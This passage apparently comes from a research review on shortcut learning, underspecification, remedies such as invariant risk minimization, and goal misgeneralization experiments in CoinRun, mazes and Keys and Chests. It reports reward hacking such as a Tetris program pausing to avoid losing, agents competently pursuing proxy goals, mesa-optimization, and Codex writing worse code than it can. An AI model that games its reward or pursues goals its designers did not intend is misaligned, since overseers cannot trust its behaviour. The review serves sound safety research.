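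The second source is how classifiers combine features. A classifier only has to separate the categories in its training data, so it can use any feature that does this. For example, standard image networks rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is a real property of animals, unlike a metal token on an X-ray, but these networks are wrong to classify animals almost entirely by texture.

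A network uses whichever available feature is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "Principle of Least Effort", a name borrowed from linguistics, where it describes how speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". How easy a feature is to learn depends on all four parts of the inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimizer. Changes to the training data can block a particular shortcut. The usual loss function for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimizers favour simple functions.

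A later experiment shows how strong the preference for simple rules can be. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of a standard ten-category collection, using the same colour and position for all images in a category. A ResNet-18 network normally reached 94.01% accuracy on unaltered test images, but after training on the altered ones it reached only 15.56%, when guessing would give about 10%. When Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto pictures from other categories, the network's answers matched the pixel's category rather than the picture's 72.43% of the time. Even a network that had already learned to recognise the objects came to rely on the pixel when they trained it further on the altered images.

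The 2020 paper comes closest to the forum's account when it discusses behaviour outside the training data. Image networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although people see no guitar there. Such a network has generalised very widely from its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it has failed "to generalise in the intended direction", rather than failed to learn or to generalise at all. Mikulik had made a similar point in August 2019, when he distinguished losing capability from competently pursuing a wrong objective. But he was describing agents that could direct their skills at different targets, whereas the guitar network has an unintended category and outputs only a label.

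Geirhos and colleagues are also more reluctant than forum writers to credit a system with abilities. They adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903 and advise researchers not to infer a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result. A researcher following this advice would naturally conclude from a failed test that the system never had the ability. Forum writers worried more about systems that do have the ability but use it for something else.

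"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" has a passage on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't discuss an agent that received correct rewards, kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal, though the paper's vocabulary could describe one. One example is a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The paper treats this as reward hacking, the exploitation of a loophole in the reward, so the program's objective was flawed. The paper also discusses the gap between simulation and reality, where a robot adapts to details of its simulated training environment and then does badly in the real world. Engineers reduce this gap by varying colours, textures and lighting in the simulation. A robot that fails in this way may simply have lost a skill.

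### Looking for what stays the same

A year before this survey appeared, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training method to prevent the problem. The method relies on the fact that spurious correlations tend to vary from place to place. Suppose that 80% of cows stand in green pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass differs in strength between the two countries, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which hides this difference. The paper proposed keeping the data in separate "environments" and learning only the correlations that stay the same in all of them.

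They illustrate the idea with three quantities:

X₁ = random noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

Suppose the task is to predict Y from X₁, which is a cause of Y, and X₂, which is an effect of Y. A standard regression on both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). The weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 in one where σ² is 20. The regression relies mostly on X₂ because X₂ is the better predictor. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If something in a new environment sets X₂ to a million, the regression on both variables will be far off, while the regression on X₁ alone will work as before.

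Invariant risk minimization (IRM) generalises this to neural networks. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ for the average loss, or risk, in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

on condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment.

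If Φ keeps information about grass, the best classifier will give it one weight in the 80% country and another in the 90% country, so no single w is best in both. The condition can hold only if Φ drops the grass. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the authors used an approximation. They fix w at the number 1 and add a penalty for each environment:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

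If the slope is zero, a small change to w would not improve predictions in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The network had to sort the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers reversed each label with 25% probability, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

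| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that used colour and did far worse than guessing once the correlation reversed. IRM produced a network that was less accurate in training but came close to the accuracy of one trained without colour.

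This experiment differs from the red-door mazes in how well the unwanted rule scores in training. In the mazes, an agent that seeks red things earns the same reward as one that seeks doors. With the coloured digits, the unwanted rule scores higher, because colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time and shape only 75%. Ordinary training found the rule with the lower loss, so a forum writer could reasonably blame the objective and call this a failure of outer alignment.

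David Krueger proposed a simpler penalty. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in risk between environments. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, an author of the survey on shortcuts, was also one of the authors. Their preferred version minimises

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

where m is the number of environments, Var is the variance of their risks and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the coloured digits, a colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10%, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. A shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both, which adds up to 0.50 with no variance. If we use these error rates as the risks, the shape rule wins once β exceeds 80. The method reached 68.7% in the test environment. Its weakness is that some environments are harder than others for good reasons, and the penalty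 can then push a model to do equally badly everywhere.

Krueger and colleagues also tried the method on agents. They added spurious features to what simulated robots observed in tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite, and found that their penalty gave better results than either IRM or ordinary training. Krueger was studying spurious correlations in reinforcement learning two years before the goal misgeneralization papers. But the experiment only compared how well the agents performed the intended tasks, and did not test whether they were skilfully pursuing a different goal.

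### Why the remedies disappointed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, soon found that it offered little advantage in practice. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image collections. They gave every method the same network designs and the same amount of tuning. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%.

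Part of the difference from the earlier result comes from how researchers choose settings such as λ. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings without looking at test data, IRM scored 51.8% on the coloured digits and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used test data to choose them, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. These figures average over tests that each hold out a different environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% above. IRM could therefore find the right rule, but only if someone already knew what the new data would look like, which a method for unforeseen changes can't rely on. Krueger and colleagues later tested their own method on four of the image collections, and it scored within one point of ordinary training on each.

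Mathematical analysis supported the same conclusion. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) modelled data in which some features have a fixed link to the label and others, such as background, have a link that varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features. Photographs have many varying features, and researchers seldom have more than a few environments.

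IRM does worse in the nonlinear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is always a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training data, yet has almost no accuracy when the correlations reverse. IRM's penalty for shortcuts therefore doesn't reliably separate this predictor from the right one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM chooses an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another available one.

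These results show that researchers had identified the problem but not solved it. Each method assumes that something stays constant between environments, and the training data can't confirm that it will stay constant in a new one. The results don't prove that the approach can't work, however. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that other methods might improve if given the same care they had given ordinary training. They also questioned whether the standard tests were realistic, since it may be unreasonable, for instance, to expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons.

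### Equal scores, different rules

On the coloured digits, the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their real-world example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so any network that made the best possible predictions on those images would have to use them. But the marks would be missing if the network examined a patient before a doctor did.

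Underspecification is a different problem, because the right rule and the wrong ones score equally well, even on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The red-door mazes and the stars and moons are both examples.

D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemic modeling. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this difference, but not b and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both versions fit the early figures equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second. The value of D at which a learning algorithm starts its search can affect which version it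 returns.

To test whether large neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

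They found the same pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable confidence estimates for all four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new type.

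The language experiment measured one shortcut, reliance on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others that did the task about equally well.

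These experiments provide the kind of evidence that "Risks from Learned Optimization" lacked for its argument about unidentifiability. D'Amour and colleagues measured an equivalent effect in classifiers and showed that even an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, can alter the result. Their evidence does not show whether a network contains an objective. A model that associates doctors with men, for example, has a bad rule for comparing sentences, and we can explain its behavior without assuming that it has an objective.

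### Shortcuts in systems that act

Some academic researchers had already studied shortcuts in agents. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, examined behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the expert's braking very well from the light. But when the network drives the car, it has to decide when to brake, and the light stays off until it does. The network has mistaken an effect of the expert's action for its cause, an error called causal confusion. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians in front of the car, and drives better.

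Distribution shift arises here even if the roads stay the same, because the recordings show situations that followed from the expert's actions, while the trained network encounters situations that follow from its own. De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on control tasks and video games by displaying the expert's previous action on the screen. In Pong, networks that saw this action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played.

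De Haan and colleagues found the same sign in earlier research on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it averaged more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38) and needed more human interventions (2.94 versus 1.30). To correct such errors, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then identified the right subset by trying different ones in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagreed. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so it matters which ones they test.

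Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify misleading inputs by varying the state in which a system starts, without further help from the expert. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes causal confusion in reward functions that robots learned from human preferences, even when people had supplied many comparisons. This is closer to a learned goal, because an agent trained on such a reward would pursue the wrong feature. But the reward itself would be wrong, whereas the reward in the red-door mazes was correct.

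Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent that learns from rewards can connect reward with irrelevant features of what it observes. To isolate this problem, they kept the workings of an environment fixed and changed only its appearance. As *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises the design, each version combines the same useful features with different decorative ones. Good actions remain good in every version, so a loss of reward must come from the change in appearance. For a simple one-step control problem, Song and colleagues proved that some gap between performance in training and on new versions is unavoidable under standard training conditions.

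This is close to goal misgeneralization, with an agent, a correct reward and a spurious feature. But these experiments measure lost performance. The confused driver brakes at the wrong times and hits things, which looks like a loss of skill. A fall in reward on a new version of an environment doesn't show whether the agent has lost its skill or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Mikulik criticized single measures of robustness for this reason.

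### Where the research stands

Ordinary training remained hard to beat. *ERM++* (Teterwak et al., 2023) reports that carefully choosing the training length, starting parameters and use of the data raised ordinary training's results by more than 5% with a ResNet-50. This improved version beat every specialised method on the image collections Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled.

Researchers have kept looking for a general remedy. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) still described shortcuts as a common cause of many failures of neural networks, and proposed to detect them from patterns in which groups of artificial neurons are active together. They tested this on ResNet-18, a small image network, so we can't infer from their results how often the leading models of 2026 rely on shortcuts. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*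 (2025) continues the work on IRM, including for data with no record of their environments.

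## What did the first goal misgeneralization experiments show?

Langosco and colleagues (2022) designed four video-game experiments to distinguish agents that lose their skills from agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In each, they trained an agent with a correct reward, altered the game, and watched what the agent did. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, May 2021) had reported a first version of the experiments. The 2022 paper, which appeared at the ICML conference, added a formal definition of goal misgeneralization and further tests. Langosco and colleagues describe the results as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions.

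### Agents and devices

In the 2021 version, a system had a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helped predict what it would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behavior the intentional stance. This definition excludes a system that acts at random, but it doesn't measure how well the description fits. The conference paper uses a measure from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

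Orseau and colleagues begin with examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas a desire to reach the ground would leave us still having to explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposes moves for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description, even when the network reacts to each position without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by the function it optimizes.

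Langosco and colleagues apply this to a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy. They define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The first line averages the probability of the trajectory, if something were pursuing R, over every candidate objective R. The weights η_agt(R) are how plausible each objective was beforehand. The second line does the same for every device d. We can find p_dev(τ | d) just by running the rule d in the environment, but the choice of p_agt(τ | R) is less obvious. One option is to make a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that trajectories with more reward are more likely. Another is to train a fresh agent on R and see how often it produces the trajectory.

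A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for its trajectories there. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to rank the candidate objectives by how well each explains the trajectory, and so estimate which one the policy appears to pursue.

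Read literally, this definition doesn't require the goal to be wrong. An agent that runs straight for the coin and usually dies on the way would qualify, because it is goal-directed and earns little reward. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that excludes this case. Under that version, the policy must behave like a maximizer of a second reward function, R′, in both the training and test environments. A maximizer of the intended reward would behave the same way in training but differently in the test.

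To check their definition, Langosco and colleagues scripted four kinds of trajectory on a 20-by-20 grid. Each imitates a policy that learned to reach a goal in one fixed square. In the capability failure trajectories, the agent starts from an unfamiliar square and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses its training route, which it then follows.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
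|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: goes to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. The two numbers for the misgeneralizing policy differ by 15.9, so if the logarithms are natural, its trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The robust policy also counts as an agent, and only its high reward distinguishes it from the misgeneralizing one.

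The check shows that the formula can separate clear cases, but the misgeneralizing trajectory took the shortest path to the wrong square because the researchers had scripted it to. The result also depends on which devices the researchers allowed. These devices could respond only to their own last action and the type of square in front of them, so they had no simple way to imitate a path to a distant target.

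### When the failure can occur

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization needs two conditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations. An agent that practises on a few fixed levels can memorise a sequence of moves, and it will then be incompetent in a new level. Second, there must be a proxy, a different reward function correlated with the intended one in training but diverging from it in the new environment.

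Both conditions are easy to meet, since developers need varied training to produce a capable system and complex environments contain many proxies. Even when both are met, an agent may still learn the intended goal, depending mostly on its inductive bias. The authors expect an agent to learn a proxy if it uses simpler features than the intended goal or is denser, meaning it gives feedback more often. Koch and colleagues had also suggested, following Hubinger and colleagues, that proxies are more likely when the true reward is hard to predict without them. They thought a larger network might reduce the problem because it could model the true reward better. The four experiments did not test this.

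The paper compares the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where Amin and Singh had distinguished two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. Some reward functions are equivalent, as when one doubles every reward in the other, and confusing them does no harm. Others lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has not seen. Goal misgeneralization can arise from this second ambiguity, when situations that distinguish the agent's goal from the intended one first appear after training.

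The experiments also show how goal misgeneralization differs from a flawed reward. A system that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on it, but these agents scored poorly on the reward they were trained on.

### Four games

All four environments come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with program-generated levels, designed to test whether agents could cope with levels they had not seen. Langosco and colleagues usually trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents' networks received only the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones. In each experiment, the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

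| Environment | The agent earns reward for | Training | Test | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random reachable place | Move right |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Go to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Go to the yellow object |
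| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

CoinRun became the standard example. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) calls the ordinary and altered versions of the game the "flagship environment pair", and DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. The misleading correlation was in the game from the beginning. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, the agent started at the far left of every level and the coin was at the far right, with obstacles in between.

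The agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles when the coin was moved. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues used a change in the screen's contrast as an example of a capability failure in the same game. Which skills an agent keeps therefore depends on what changes as well as on the agent.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had expected this kind of remedy to become exponentially harder as the intended objective grew more complex. The CoinRun result doesn't test that prediction, because the intended objective was simple and the researchers already knew which correlation to break.

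### Did the agent ignore the coin?

Langosco and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", but one of their own measurements suggests that this is too strong. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it on the way to the end, so they calculated how often the agent would have collected an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Seeing the coin therefore appears to have had some effect on its behavior.

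Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, retrained the agent and scored it differently. The retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance over so many levels, but it might reflect the agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the invisible coin test, which used a different baseline. Armstrong and colleagues also found a level in which the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

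The same paper tested a proprietary method from Aligned AI that forms two candidate reward functions from unlabelled images of the altered levels and lets a person choose between them. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and would turn back for it. Scores in this game fall within a fairly narrow range, because a policy that takes no account of the coin still gets it in more than half of levels, while one that seeks it gets it in fewer than three quarters. An agent's path is therefore better evidence of its apparent goal than the number of coins it collects.

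A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), scored policies on the proxy reward as well as the intended one, without using the proxy in training. The policies that did badly on the intended reward were still skilled enough to earn the proxy reward, which helps to rule out incompetence as the explanation for their low scores.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The first maze experiment resembles CoinRun, but its proxy is a location instead of a direction. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, enlarging the region for each new agent. The agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.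 In CoinRun, a few training levels with the coin elsewhere had been enough to weaken the agent's reliance on its proxy. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent heading for the corner still gets rewarded when the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward.

"Ignores" is also too strong for at least one of these maze agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from these experiments that had trained with cheese in a five-by-five-square corner region. It still reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

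The second maze experiment removed position as a clue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The agent was then tested in mazes that contained both a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Koch and colleagues described a similar result, in which an agent trained on a yellow gem went to a yellow star rather than a red gem.

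Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The agent generalized correctly if they wanted yellow things but pursued the wrong goal if they wanted lines, and the training reward is the same either way. In CoinRun, the coin is still there to collect after the change, so the reward function still determines which outcome is right. In the second maze, neither test object is the one that earned reward in training, so only the designers' intentions determine which is right.

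In Keys and Chests, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening a chest earns reward. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that concentrates on keys does well. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to seek keys because picking them up is a less sparse signal than opening chests.

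The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in a corner of the screen, which were the ones it already held. This behaviour is difficult to classify because it fits the goal of collecting keys, but an agent that treats an inventory display as part of the maze also misunderstands how the game works. Under the paper's own distinction, understanding the environment is part of capability.

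The researchers chose each of these changes to separate the reward from a proxy they had in mind. The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen in agents with good general skills, but not how often it would happen after a change that nobody had designed to separate the two.

### Two parts of one agent, two proxies

All of these agents had an actor and a critic built on a shared network. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates the reward the agent can expect from its current state, and training uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. An agent might run past the coin because the critic's estimates are high for the wrong states, or because the estimates are accurate but the actor's choices don't match them.

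Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimates, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They cautioned that the maps did not rule out some influence from the coin.

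The actor's proxy might still have been "move right" or "go to the wall", which produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level. To tell them apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through this wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that pursued what the critic scored highly would have stopped there or turned back.

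The actor had therefore learned to move right, and the critic to assign high value to the wall. The paper calls what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and concludes that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. The finding also makes it harder to speak of the agent as having a single goal, since its actor and critic generalized differently from the same training.

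This result also bears on mesa-optimization. The critic's estimate is the closest thing in this network to an explicit score of how good a situation is, but the actor does not choose the actions that would raise it. The actor could contain its own search process, but these experiments did not look for one. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization" and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. They think mesa-optimization can also occur without goal misgeneralization, because a mesa-optimizer could pursue the right objective by unwanted means. For example, a prediction system could make its own predictions come true.

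Moving right while jumping over obstacles may even be a borderline case between an agent and a device, like the thermostat. The two mixtures could in principle decide the question, but the authors concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because a group of interacting agents does not fit naturally into either class. They therefore base their claims about the trained game agents on observed behaviour and on tests such as the permeable wall, rather than on the formal definition.

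### Colour, shape and the random seed

The second maze experiment seemed to show that agents generalize by colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate why.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original mazes. The game shrinks its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which can make small objects disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. They call the original preference for the gem "relatively weak" evidence, since the agent can't choose a line it can't see.

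They built a simpler version with mazes of five by five squares, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by the share of levels in which an agent reached one object before the other. Agents walked over an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted a share of 80% as a full preference.

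Most agents trained on a yellow line kept their skill and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as skilful. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The first test alone suggests that the agents go by colour, but some agents in the second test appear to go by shape.

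The explanation lies in how the agents receive images, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel will see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the green line were relying on the green channel.

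Two further results support this account. The game's background textures are not equally bright in all three color channels, which might explain why red and green lines gave different results. With plain black backgrounds, the results were much more similar. Across agents, the choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between a yellow gem and a red line (R² = 0.56), a clear relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected.

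Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain one of their results. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries any information about the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers also warn that their small mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect agents in more complex visual environments to show real preferences between colour and shape.

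"Go to the yellow object" predicted what most agents did in one test, but it didn't accurately describe what they had learned to detect. A behavioral objective inferred from a single test can therefore fail to predict behavior in another. The maze results also extend D'Amour and colleagues' finding about random seeds to agents, by showing that the seed can change which object an agent skilfully pursues.

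Some of these differences are rare. In a group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent behaviour across ten seeds, but a sample of ten has only about a 2% chance of including a type of agent that occurs once in 500 training runs.

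## What did DeepMind's paper add?

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning and tested it in video games. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind published *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. Their definition applies to any learning system, and their examples include language models as well as game-playing agents. They also argued that the same failure could be catastrophic in much more capable systems.

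### A definition for any learning system

The DeepMind paper starts from the standard account of learning. A system can compute any of a family of functions f_θ, where θ is its adjustable parameters, and a scoring function s measures how well each function does on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well in training but behave differently on the test data. D'Amour and colleagues had already measured this underspecification in classifiers. Inductive bias and chance determine which setting training finds.

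To separate goal misgeneralization from other failures, DeepMind's paper defines capabilities and goals. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with the training needed to learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training further on a small amount of data. The paper adapts this definition from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes OpenAI's programming model Codex. Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and the gap was wider for larger models. The Codex paper calls a model misaligned if it gives an answer the user doesn't want, even though it can give the right one and can tell which one the user wants.

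A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. The same behaviour can fit several goals, and which goals it fits can change with the setting. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training is consistent with both "collect the coin" and "run to the end", but after the coin moves it is consistent only with the second. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting but its behaviour there is consistent with another goal instead.

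The definition that Langosco and colleagues based on agents and devices would count an agent that usually dies on its way to the coin as a case of goal misgeneralization. DeepMind's definition fixes this by requiring the agent to be capable, so an agent that can't reach the coin even after a little tuning has a capability failure instead.

The new definition doesn't refer to rewards, so it covers a classifier's labels and a language model's text as well as an agent's actions. It also doesn't require the model to search over options or represent a goal internally. The paper describes mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model does search. This use of "mesa-optimization" is looser than the 2019 usage, because Hubinger and colleagues allowed for a mesa-optimizer with the right objective.

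The phrase "some other goal" is a weak point, since almost any behaviour does some task well, even if that task is just staying in a corner, as a stuck robot does. For their examples, the DeepMind researchers therefore required a non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal score. They also called their definition of capability provisional. It requires a model to visibly keep its skills in the new setting, which is easier to check than how quickly the model could learn the intended task.

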